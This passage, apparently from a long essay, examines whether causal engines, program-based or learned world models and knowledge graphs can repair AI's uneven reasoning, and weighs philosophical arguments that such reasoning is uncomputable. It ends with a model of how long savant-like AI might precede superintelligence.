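| A shared cause | Y does not change | X does not change |

If each variable changes when the system sets the other, the two affect each other. A shared cause could also exist alongside a direct effect, and this table would not show it.

A system can choose its next experiment by calculating how much each would reduce its uncertainty on average. For example, if it gives an 80 per cent probability to X causing Y and 10 per cent to each alternative, it should set X first, because setting X should provide 0.72 bits of information and setting Y only 0.47.

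Some experiments are impossible or unethical, such as assigning people to smoke for 30 years, but researchers may be able to intervene on something else. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (2022) presents algorithms that take a causal graph and find other variables to manipulate so that the desired effect can be calculated. The slowest of three such algorithms takes time proportional to the fifth power of the number of variables in the worst case, so doubling the number could make it 32 times slower, but it is still fast enough for most graphs that people draw.

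Measuring something new may be enough to make an effect calculable. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds every arrow in a graph for which more detailed knowledge of the mechanism would do this. In the smoking example, the arrow from smoking to disease is one of these, because measuring tar, which lies between the two, made the effect calculable.

The calculation takes few resources compared with the experiments. A trial needs nearly 400 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 50 to 60 per cent, and about a hundred times as many to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 51 per cent. In a simulation or a computer game, however, an experiment may take only a fraction of a second.

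Designing good experiments also depends on considering the right hypothesis. An agent that assumes one blicket is always enough to light the machine has no reason to test objects in pairs. Even every possible experiment on X and Y would leave some counterfactual questions unanswered, as the two coin worlds showed.

### Writing theories as programs

A program can serve as a theory of a small world. It specifies what exists and what each action does, so a computer can run it to predict what would happen next. The system writes such a program, tests it on everything it has observed, and revises it wherever the predictions fail. It then plans by using the program to simulate many sequences of actions and choosing one that reaches the goal. If the world behaves differently from the prediction, it revises the program again.

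In a simple game, for instance, the system's first rule might be that pressing "right" moves the player one square to the right. This works until the player meets a wall and stays put. The system could add an exception for that square, or a rule that walls block movement. Both fit the observations, but only the second will work on the next level.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent of this kind called EMPA, for "exploring, modelling and planning agent". Its theories describe the types of object in a game, what happens when two of them touch, and how a player wins or loses. It judges each theory θ by Bayes' rule:

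P(θ | observations, actions) ∝ P(observations | θ, actions) × P(θ)

With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories. But each collision between objects tests one rule almost independently of the others, so EMPA can eliminate huge numbers of theories at once. It looks for informative experiments by planning to bring together types of object that it has never seen touch.

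Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured learning efficiency, which combines how many levels a player won with how few steps it took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of the games. DDQN, a neural network that learns by reinforcement without a theory, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. With mostly random exploration in place of its deliberate experiments, EMPA failed badly at games that require several steps in order, such as fetching a key to open a door.

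EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to interpret a picture. Its theories were also in a version of the language the designers had used to write the games, so the right kind of theory was always available and EMPA only had to find it. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) notes that the method cannot describe a world that this language does not cover.

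WorldCoder, from 2024, removes much of that restriction by having a language model write the theory in Python, a general programming language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes functions that describe how the world changes and which outcomes earn a reward. Once these functions work, the system can plan without calling the language model again.

Later systems improved different parts of the loop. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) searches over many alternative versions of a program instead of repeatedly repairing one. TheoryCoder (2025), described in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), plans first in abstract terms such as "get the key" and then works out the individual moves, which makes long plans much easier to find.

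The approach can be cheap. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote a program for the rules of Connect Four, and a standard search algorithm used it to choose moves. This combination won 29 games to 1 against the same language model playing directly. All the experiments cost about $2. However, the model was given the rules, so it was translating a known theory into code. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) observes that building and repairing such programs often takes substantial computation, presumably because a system needs many more revisions in less familiar worlds.

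A program can pass its tests and still lose, as the title of the Connect Four paper, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, indicates. Suppose the program is wrong about one position in a thousand. A test on 1,000 random positions would find no errors 37 per cent of the time, but a search through 10,000 positions would meet about ten. Planning makes this worse because the search picks moves that lead to positions the program counts as wins, including those it counts wrongly.

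In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested whether writing a program helps an already capable model. He gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions. One version of the agent had to keep notes on the game's rules in words. A second also had to maintain a program. A third also had to simplify the program regularly and check that it reproduced every recorded screen exactly. The table gives their scores out of 100.

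| Model and effort | Notes only | Program | Simplified and checked program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34 | 34 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41 | 45 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59 | 51 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73 | 70 | 75 |

The program alone slightly lowered GPT-5.5's score. Adding simplification and checks produced the best score every time, though by only two points in the last row, and used much more computation. Each agent played each game once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Because all the agents could run short pieces of code, the experiment measures the value of a lasting program rather than of programming in general.

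### Learning a world model

Writing a program is impractical when the world consists of camera images or a robot's movements. A neural network can instead learn to predict what will happen. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers, then learns how an action changes that list. The system plans by using the network to predict the results of possible actions.

The Dreamer agents, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, practise mostly in such an imagined world. They act for a while, use the results to improve the world model, and train on sequences that the model generates. They therefore need less real experience, which can be slow or dangerous to collect. One version learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without copying human players.

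Yann LeCun favours a "joint-embedding" design, which does not try to predict every pixel. Its error is:

error = ‖f(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the present observation, a is an action, y is the next observation, E compresses an observation, and f predicts the compressed version of y, so the network can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. But if E turned every observation into the same list of numbers, the error would be zero and the network would have learned nothing. Designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

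*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a world model would let a system plan and transfer its knowledge to new tasks without further training. The paper presents this as a promising direction but does not measure it.

Evidence from unfamiliar games is less encouraging. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with several kinds of AI on 12 games whose rules the players had to discover. It measured how far each system's distribution of steps to a first win differed from people's, with 0 meaning no difference. EfficientZeroV2, which learns a world model and plans with it, scored 3.22. DDQN, which learns no world model, scored 3.07, and EMPA scored 0.49. Once EfficientZeroV2 had learned a game, it could repeat a win almost as efficiently as people, but it needed far more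 experience than they did to learn the game.

This is a fair test of quick learning but not of learned world models in general, because EfficientZeroV2 began each game with no useful knowledge. A model that had already learned from a lot of video might do better. But it could still have learned misleading correlations if the video rarely showed unusual actions, as the taxi networks did when trained only on efficient routes.

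Some systems fall between a written program and a learned model. *CWM* (2025) describes a language model with 32 billion parameters that Meta trained on records of what Python programs do at each step, so that it can simulate code without running it. *Code World Model* (2026) instead describes a system in which a program keeps track of what exists in a virtual world and a learned video model draws it. The program can keep a record of an object that has gone out of view, while the video model produces appearances that would be very tedious to program.

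### Explicit concepts for each domain

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) attribute weak reasoning to training data that rarely state a domain's concepts and rules explicitly. They argue that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, where people had already built rigorous concepts. For other domains, they propose building such concepts and then training a small model on them. They call the result "domain-specific superintelligence".

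A knowledge graph can record a domain's concepts as a collection of facts, each linking two things by a named relation. A medical graph might contain the facts "drug A blocks enzyme B" and "enzyme B breaks down drug C". A program can follow these links and write a question about what happens to the level of drug C when a patient starts taking drug A. The answer is that it rises, and the links the program followed are the steps of the reasoning. Training on many such questions should teach a model to combine facts as well as recall them.

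In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) generated 24,000 questions with worked reasoning from a medical knowledge graph and used them to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The trained model did significantly better than other reasoning models on questions from 15 areas of medicine. But Dedhia and colleagues designed the test themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing, preferably with questions that require facts or relations missing from the graph.

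A knowledge graph is also only a partial theory. It can record that one thing increases another without recording by how much, so when two effects oppose each other, the graph may not determine the net result. Someone also has to build and correct the graph. If a link is wrong, the model will learn the same mistake from every question that uses it.

Belova and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's specialised systems as evidence that AI can surpass humans in narrow fields. AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and shogi from their rules alone, AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They acknowledge that these systems work only in the settings their designers built, and that success depends largely on having a clear way to score the results. If language models' strength in mathematics and programming also comes mainly from answers that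 computers can check, a knowledge graph for history would not help much unless someone also found a way to check historical explanations.

One proposal would connect many such specialists through a model that divides up each request and combines their answers. This might cover many domains, but the coordinating model would have to recognise which domains a new problem involves. The system would still fail on a problem that needs a concept from outside all of those domains.

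Schneider suggests that a hybrid of symbolic programs and language models might even reach superintelligence if its designers found the best way to combine the parts, but she doubts that the public would widely adopt hybrids if they cost more to run. The evidence on cost is mixed. The symbolic part often needs less computation than the language model, as in the Connect Four experiment, where a short program replaced many calls to a language model. Hybrids become expensive to run when the language model has to propose and revise many candidates. AlphaProof, for example, needed several days of computation for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A hospital might pay more for a system that makes fewer errors, but someone who wants help with an email probably would not.

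### More training and more time to think

Without changing a model's design, developers can also train it on more data or more problems, or let it write more intermediate work before it answers. Many people expected the deficits to remain. Tsividis and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no algorithm of the time could account for how people learn so many tasks so quickly, and proposed built-in theories as the remedy.

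Five years later, Botos and colleagues gave ordinary reasoning models the same type of game. The best of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 0.28 for its difference from human learning times, closer to people than EMPA's 0.49. It had only a text description of the screen, general hints about such games, and a record of its own earlier reasoning, with no special language for theories and no training on each game.

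Some of the gap remained, with people solving 75 per cent of the levels and the best reasoning model solving 65 per cent, about the same as EMPA. Some models also repeated the exact path of their first win even after describing a shorter one. This was less common in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it does not look like a permanent feature of the design.

Rodionov's results support the same conclusion. With notes only, moving from GPT-5.4 at high effort to GPT-5.5 at extra high effort raised the score by 38 points. Adding a simplified and checked program raised it by 2 to 13 points. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, with notes only, completed every level of the public games in 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. It did not need the program to finish the games, but requiring one still improved the score and let the model succeed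 with less effort.

These games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so its training may have included them. Rodionov hid their names and blocked internet access, but a model could still recognise a game from the screen. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on private games are better evidence that stronger models learn new rules, even with the same simple harness that earlier models had failed with.

Together, these results make it hard to argue that language models need a built-in theory or causal engine to work out how a small world operates, though one might still be useful. Rodionov's agents could all write files and run code, and the harness also made a large difference to Astra's scores. GPT-5.6 Sol may have written its own temporary programs when it needed them.

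Extra attempts help most when something can check the answers. If a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of independent attempts, 60 attempts give it about a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. A proof checker or a set of software tests can then identify it. Without a checker, the three or so correct answers may be hard to tell from the 57 or so wrong ones. If every attempt relies on the same misconception, more attempts will not help.

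Thinking longer also cannot supply information the model lacks, such as whether doctors measured the kidney stones before or after treatment. It does not change the model's weights either, so it would not let GPT-5 store new memories.

Thinking time also adds to the cost of every question, whereas training is paid for once. Belova and colleagues say that reasoning models raise the cost of a query by orders of magnitude, though they also cite a finding that a model with enough time to think can outperform one 14 times its size. Rodionov's agents typically took between four and five hours to play one game, and one took 53 hours. He used nine subscriptions costing $1,800 in total. In an early test, paying by usage instead cost about five times what he had projected from the subscription runs.

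### Matching the repair to the deficit

An examiner who knows which tests a system failed can choose among these repairs.

| Diagnosed deficit | Repair to try | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the causes correctly but miscalculates an effect | Identification algorithm and tested statistical code | The graph omits a hidden cause |
| Cannot tell which of several causal explanations is right | An experiment or a new measurement | The true explanation is not on the list |
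| Cannot work backwards from what happened | A program that tries every possible hidden state | Several states fit what happened |
| Finds local rules but no consistent theory of a small world | A simplified program, checked against all past observations | The program is wrong about situations it has not met |
| Cannot predict scenes or movements | A learned world model | The training data lack unusual actions |
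| Knows a domain's facts but does not combine them | Training on questions from a knowledge graph | The graph has gaps or errors |
| Succeeds occasionally or runs out of room | More time and attempts, with a checker | The model never finds the right answer |

A newer model with more time to think is a sensible first thing to try, because it requires no new design and has recently helped more than several of the special components. If the system still fails, the pattern of its errors should guide the choice of component. For example, a causal engine would not help a model that keeps using 0°C as the freezing point of water when a question sets it at 50°C, because the model would probably put the wrong fact into the causal graph.

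A chatbot with a causal engine may reason about treatments as well as an ordinary adult, but it remains savant-like without the engine. The examiner should therefore report results with and without the engine, as with any other tool.

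## Whether something other than computation is needed

Causal engines, written theories and learned world models are all programs, so none of them will help if the missing ability is one that no program can have. People who say that computers cannot reason about causes may mean any of three things:

- No program could do it, however long it ran.
- Some program could do it, but only with more time or data than anyone will ever have.
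- Today's programs cannot do it, but a different program could, in a reasonable time.

Route planning illustrates the difference between the last two. Suppose a driver wants the shortest route from a depot through 25 towns and back. A program that tries every order has to check 25!, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵, routes. At a billion routes a second, this would take about 490 million years. A better program stores the shortest way through each smaller group of towns and reuses it. It needs roughly 25² × 2²⁵, or 21 billion, steps, which would take 21 seconds at a billion steps a second. Someone who had timed only the first program might wrongly conclude that computers can't solve the problem.

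A low test score is likewise a fact about one program. Leading models failed almost completely at the games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra did well at them six months later. All of these models run on ordinary computers, so the earlier failures were not evidence that computers cannot work out the rules of a strange game. Felin and Holweg's case against systems that only predict from data also supports, at most, the conclusion that a different program is needed. A long series of failures by very different programs would be weak evidence that something other than computation is needed, but a strong case would have to cover every possible program.

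### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules capable of elementary arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues from this that mathematical insight is not computation. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) sets out the version in Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, which concerns computations that never stop. For example, mathematicians can see that a search for an odd number that is the sum of even numbers will run for ever.

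1. Suppose that a program A contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. Given the numbers p and n, A stops only when it has established that computation p, run on n, never stops. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that it never makes a mistake.
2. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) is then a computation on one number, so it appears somewhere in the list of all such computations, say at place k.
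3. Let n equal k. Now A(k, k) is the same computation as computation k run on k.
4. If this computation stopped, A would have established that it never stops, which is a contradiction. So it never stops, and A can never establish that.
5. We have just established it ourselves, so A does not contain all our methods after all.

The usual reply is that the argument shows only that if A is sound, the computation never stops, and a program can derive that conditional statement too. To conclude that the computation never stops, a mathematician would have to know that A is sound. But A would be an enormous description of everything mathematicians do, and mathematicians make mistakes. Gottlob Frege built a system of logic on axioms that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

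The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that such reasoning shows at most that if I am a machine, I cannot know which one. Penrose's own conclusion is close to this, since he denies only that mathematicians use a procedure they could know to be sound. They might use an unsound one, or a sound one too complicated for anyone to check. Penrose thinks it implausible that evolution or training could have produced such a procedure, but Gödel's theorem does not support that judgement about biology and engineering. The dispute continues, and Bishop quotes the philosopher John Burgess as saying that logicians don't agree on exactly where the fallacy lies.

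Even a successful version of the argument would do little to explain a savant-like profile, because few ordinary adults have ever tried to prove that a computation does not stop, and mathematics is among the subjects in which current models are strongest.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that general intelligence depends on a more everyday ability, which is to find new "affordances". These are the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to an agent with goals. An engine block is part of a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses, and the fact that it can serve as a paperweight does not imply that it can crack coconuts.

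Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works by deduction from a fixed set of categories, which it can combine in a vast number of ways but cannot add to. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it could not tell that these properties matter and the block's position does not. If the solution took several steps, the robot could not tell after any of them that it was getting closer. They conclude that no algorithm can improvise in this way and that artificial general intelligence is impossible on ordinary computers.

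The premise that uses cannot be listed is not enough to support the conclusion. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, yet a short set of rules can generate any number of them, and chatbots constantly write new ones. Similarly, a program that can simulate how hard objects break brittle ones could find a use by trying out nearby objects, without having a list of uses. Roli and colleagues accept that a program with suitable facts and rules could deduce that the block opens coconuts, but they do not count this as discovery. By that standard, a person who worked it out from what they knew about hard and brittle things would not have discovered anything.

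Their claim that algorithms only deduce is also misleading. Each step of a program follows from its rules and present state, but its conclusions need not follow deductively from its evidence. A program that becomes more confident that an object is a blicket when the machine lights up has made an uncertain inference by fixed steps. A program's categories are fixed only at a low level, such as letters or pixels. Human eyes also send the brain a fixed range of signals, yet people still form new concepts.

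Roli and colleagues think the deeper difference is that organisms maintain and repair themselves, so things can be good or bad for them, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. They also say that an AI system's inputs fully determine its outputs, with no contribution from the system's own history. In the LessWrong forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a commenter objects that a language model has such a history in the weights it learned and the text it is working on. This answers the claim about history but not the claim that nothing matters to an algorithm. However, a robot told to open a coconut already has a goal, and it is not clear why it would have to want the coconut for its own sake to work out how to open it.

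Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody could tell a sophisticated imitation of an organism from the real thing. They answer that their account of organisms explains more, including self-repair. But if the imitation could improvise as well as the organism, their claim that algorithms cannot improvise would be false, even if the two differed in other ways. Jaeger has kept to the general view that organisms and AI differ fundamentally. The notes to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) list the ability to judge which problems are relevant as one such difference.

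### Fodor on explanations that depend on everything

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an older argument that also centres on judging relevance, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). The argument concerns inference to the best explanation, in which people accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do.

Fodor's first premise is that any belief may bear on any other. For example, a doctor puzzled by a case of lead poisoning might find the answer in something she knows about glazed pottery. His second is that the quality of an explanation depends on how it fits with everything else a person believes, for instance on whether it makes the whole set simpler. His third is that each step of a classical computer program depends only on the symbols it operates on.

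A program therefore seems to face a dilemma. If it examines all its beliefs, it will take far too long. Checking every combination of 300 yes-or-no beliefs for consistency would involve 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If it examines only the relevant beliefs, it must first work out which ones are relevant, which was the original problem. AI researchers call a version of this the frame problem. Fodor concluded that general reasoning is probably not computation of the classical kind. His argument better supports the weaker claim that such reasoning would take too long, because a slow program that checks everything is still performing computation.

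One reply is that people do not meet Fodor's standard either. In the tumour experiment that Kilov cites, most people failed to use the fortress story when nothing indicated that it was relevant. If people consult a small and often badly chosen part of what they know, a program could do the same.

Language models also weaken the dilemma, because they do not search through beliefs one at a time. In a mechanism called attention, each piece of a text can influence every later piece. A text of 100,000 pieces has about 5 billion such pairs, which take a lot of calculation to process, but computers can easily do it. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, says these models seem to have solved the frame problem or made it irrelevant. He credits language, which leaves out most of what does not matter. For example, the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while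 a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million.

Rothschild wrote that only systems trained extensively on language reason well across many domains. He said a system without language would prove him wrong if it learned new video games as fast as people do. Later experiments by Botos and colleagues mostly fit his view, since reasoning models learned unfamiliar games at roughly human speed and EfficientZeroV2, which has no language, did not. EMPA is a partial exception, although its designers had given it a vocabulary made for games.

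Attention makes every part of a text available to a model, but it does not guarantee that the model will weigh each part correctly. In Apple's word problems, an irrelevant detail about kiwis misled every model tested. Fodor's problem therefore no longer seems to prevent programs from judging relevance at all, but the question of how well they judge it remains, and tests can measure that.

### Learning to behave as people do

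Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, offers a more formal route to the claim that the task is infeasible. In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has examples that each pair a situation s with something a person did in it, and she wants a program A, no longer than a set limit, for which

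Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s is the set of suitable ones in situation s, and n measures the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia only needs to do somewhat better. A proof that she can't meet even this low standard would be striking.

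The proof relies on another problem, which complexity theorists regard as intractable. The problem is to decide, given some labelled data, whether a short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or every short program does hardly better than guessing. If Ingenia had a feasible learning method that always worked, she could solve this problem by running the method on the data and checking whether the result beat chance. She therefore cannot have such a method.

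In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the flaw in the phrase "always worked". The proof requires a method that can learn from any data a fast program could generate, including data scrambled by a cryptographic code. Ingenia needs only a method that learns from human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Human chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess.

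Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply to recognising photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection, which networks learned to do years ago. It would even apply to telling dark images from bright ones. Similarly, nobody knows a method that solves the driver's problem quickly for every possible map, yet mathematicians have found routes through tens of thousands of points and proved that they are the shortest.

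A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive biases, because a learner whose biases happen to suit the data can succeed where a blind search would fail. Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that no program can learn, but an obvious candidate, messages that people have encrypted with a secret key, has little to do with intelligence.

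Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, so that question remains open. The original theorem covers only learning from recorded behaviour, so it does not apply to a system that runs its own experiments or to a program that people write by other means.

### Bishop on understanding

Bishop, a computer scientist, denies that causal reasoning would fix AI. He holds that a computer cannot understand anything, so a causal component would only give it more symbols it does not understand. He supports this with Penrose's argument and two others. He does accept that Pearl's work is a huge advance in the mathematics of causation and that it will help engineers with particular tasks.

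The first is John Searle's Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with piles of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. He follows the rules to match symbols with other symbols and passes the results outside, where people read them as answers to questions about a story. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle does not understand them. He is doing what a computer does, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Bishop answers that if someone told a joke in Chinese, Searle might respond correctly but would not find it funny.

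Bishop's own argument, "Dancing with Pixies", concerns conscious experience. A simple counter can copy a machine that moves through three states in a fixed order if we let 0 stand for the first state, 1 for the second, 2 for the third, 3 for the first again, and so on. A machine that responds to inputs has many more possible histories, but only one once we know which inputs it received, and a counter can copy that too. So can a rock, because its physical state is always changing. If going through the states of some program were enough to produce experience, rocks would have every kind of experience. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program produces experience merely by running.

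David Chalmers and others have objected that the rock copies only what the computer did, not what it would have done with a different input. Bishop replies that inputs that never arrive cannot affect experience. Whoever is right about experience, ability depends on how a system would respond to such inputs. Saying that a system can reason about causes implies that it would also have answered other questions correctly, so a rock, which cannot answer questions, does not have this ability.

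Neither Searle's argument nor Bishop's implies that a system would score low on tests. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, and Bishop's argument is about what a running program feels, if anything. A system could lack understanding in Searle's sense and still match or exceed ordinary adults on every test of causal reasoning.

Bishop also claims, mainly in his conclusion, that without real understanding machines will not be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, and that there will always be a gap between their problem-solving and ours. These claims about performance require a further premise, that good performance depends on understanding. The Chinese room counts against that premise, because Searle performs well in it without understanding Chinese. Of the three arguments Bishop uses, only Penrose's implies that people can do something that programs cannot.

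His examples are also old. He describes how Apple's Siri agreed to put a litre of books on a shopping list, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day to post racist messages, and conversations with XiaoIce, another Microsoft chatbot, had averaged 23 turns for years. He also objects that neural networks represent things as points in a space, although a banana and a door have no natural order. Today's language models represent both words as long lists of numbers and can still discuss them sensibly. These were weaknesses of particular programs, and later programs have overcome several of them.

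Whether causal reasoning will fix AI depends on what the problem is. If the problem is low scores, causal components have sometimes helped, as when a model scored higher on Corr2Cause after first drawing a graph. If the problem is that AI lacks understanding in Searle's sense, no score could show that a causal component had fixed it.

### The computationalist's answer

Computationalists think that the right program could do whatever a mind does, and they can begin their case with causal inference. Once someone has chosen the variables and drawn the graph, identification algorithms can handle the formal part, so that part needs nothing beyond computation. Bishop notes that Microsoft released DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, in 2018.

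The computationalist's more general argument is that the brain is a finite physical system governed by physical laws. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system as precisely as we like. The argument concludes that some computer could do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) set out this argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* before rejecting it.

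Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Penrose would agree, since he thinks that brains rely on physics that no computer can simulate. But Landgrebe and Smith's main objection is practical. To simulate a brain, one would need the equations and the starting state for about 10²⁶ particles, along with the surroundings that constantly affect them, and nobody could ever measure all that. They claim that a suitable program exists in principle but that nobody can obtain it. They do not say that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if we had the equations and measurements.

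This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but AI developers are not trying to do that. An aeroplane flies without simulating a bird. Developers only need a program that has the ability in question, and there may be many that work nothing like a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith's second argument would apply to those programs too. They hold that human life is "non-ergodic", meaning that averages over many cases need not describe any single history. In their example, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability in each round. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the starting amount. But a typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has about half a per cent of the original money left. They argue that a program that learns from past data is not guaranteed to succeed in a world that keeps changing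 in new ways.

The taxi networks that failed after a few detours show that a system that learns from the past can fail when conditions change. But people also learn from the past and have no guarantee about the future, so the lack of a guarantee can't explain why people cope better. To explain that, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify something in the brain that no program can share.

Brains are also evidence against the claim that these abilities take too long to exercise, since a brain does so in seconds. They are weaker evidence about how long the abilities take to acquire, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape nervous systems before any person began to learn.

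### Choosing the variables

The computationalist's first argument is limited because causal algorithms start from variables that someone has already chosen. Pearl's "mini-Turing test", in which a machine answers causal questions about a simple story, also assumes that the machine receives the story in a suitable form.

A bad choice of variables can make a causal question meaningless. Suppose one type of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it, but a researcher has recorded only the total. The effect of raising total cholesterol by ten units then has no definite value, because it depends on which type increases. No calculation with the total alone can solve this, so someone has to think of dividing it into the two types.

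A program cannot try every possible variable. Twenty yes-or-no measurements have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of answers. A new yes-or-no variable could assign either value to each combination, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible variables. The program has to favour some kinds of variable over others, and those it favours may not include the useful ones. Researchers have proved that programs can recover hidden variables under particular assumptions, for example about how the variables produce the data, but nobody has a general algorithm that provably finds adequate variables.

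Roli and colleagues make the stronger claim that learning programs can find correlations only between variables that someone outside the program has defined. Othello-GPT's internal board and Astra's notation for its games are counterexamples. These programs found useful variables without a guarantee of success, as people do. Physicists, for example, had no procedure that was certain to lead them to latent heat. The lack of a proven algorithm is therefore a good reason to doubt any particular system's choice of variables, but not to think that people choose theirs by something other than computation.

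### What would count as evidence

No set of test results could prove that an ability is uncomputable, because a program could store the answers to any finite list of questions in a table and look them up. Pearl dismisses such tables because one that covered every possible question about a story would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Such a table would be infeasible, but it would still be a program. Evidence that an ability is uncomputable would have to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of the brain.

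| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No program can do it | Brains use a physical process that no computer can simulate, and people lose the ability without it | A program does as well as adults on new problems of every relevant kind |
| It would take too long | For every design tried, the computation needed multiplies with each added step, while people slow down only a little | The computation needed grows slowly as problems get harder |
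| It needs a different program | Another design succeeds with similar resources | The same program succeeds on a sound test or with more time |

An examiner could test the claims of Roli and colleagues with improvisation problems in a simulated world. Each problem would have a few newly invented objects and a goal, such as getting a ball out of a tube, and the solution would use an object in a way that no description mentions. Some problems would need one such use, and others two, three or four combined. AI systems and ordinary adults would attempt the same problems. If a system kept up with the adults as the number of uses rose, an algorithm would have improvised. If the best systems of several different designs managed one use but needed a hundred times more computation for each additional one, while most adults kept solving the problems, the claim that the task is infeasible for algorithms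 would become much more credible.

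## Judging whether savant-like systems come before superintelligence

Even if programs can acquire every ability that people have, they may acquire some long before others. A superintelligence must greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, whereas a savant-like system needs to do so in only some. AI can't become superhuman in virtually all domains before it is superhuman in some, so the claim that savant-like systems come first is nearly true by definition.

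### How long the gap could last

Imagine that superintelligence requires ten abilities, and that AI becomes superhuman at each of them independently, after a random wait that averages ten years. Assume also that the waits follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of success in the coming year never changes, however long developers have already waited. With all ten abilities outstanding, the first should arrive after 10/10 = 1 year on average. Nine remain, so the next takes another 10/9 years, and so on. The expected time until the last one arrives is:

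10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/2 + 10/1 ≈ 29.3 years

The average gap between the first ability and the last is therefore about 28 years, and the wait for the last two accounts for 15 of those years. If all ten depended on the same breakthrough, they would arrive together. If only some shared breakthroughs, the abilities would arrive in groups.

| Independent groups of abilities | First arrives (years) | Last arrives (years) | Gap (years) |
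|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 29.3 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The result also depends on how superintelligence is defined. If "virtually all" means nine abilities out of ten, and the abilities arrive independently, superintelligence comes after 19.3 years instead of 29.3.

The claim is only nearly true because a savant-like system must also be clearly worse than ordinary adults at something. AI could have skipped the savant-like stage by reaching the adult level at everything before it became superhuman at anything, but calculators were superhuman at arithmetic decades ago. Among broader systems, GPT-5 matched or exceeded educated adults at mathematics while scoring well below people on a test of spatial reasoning.

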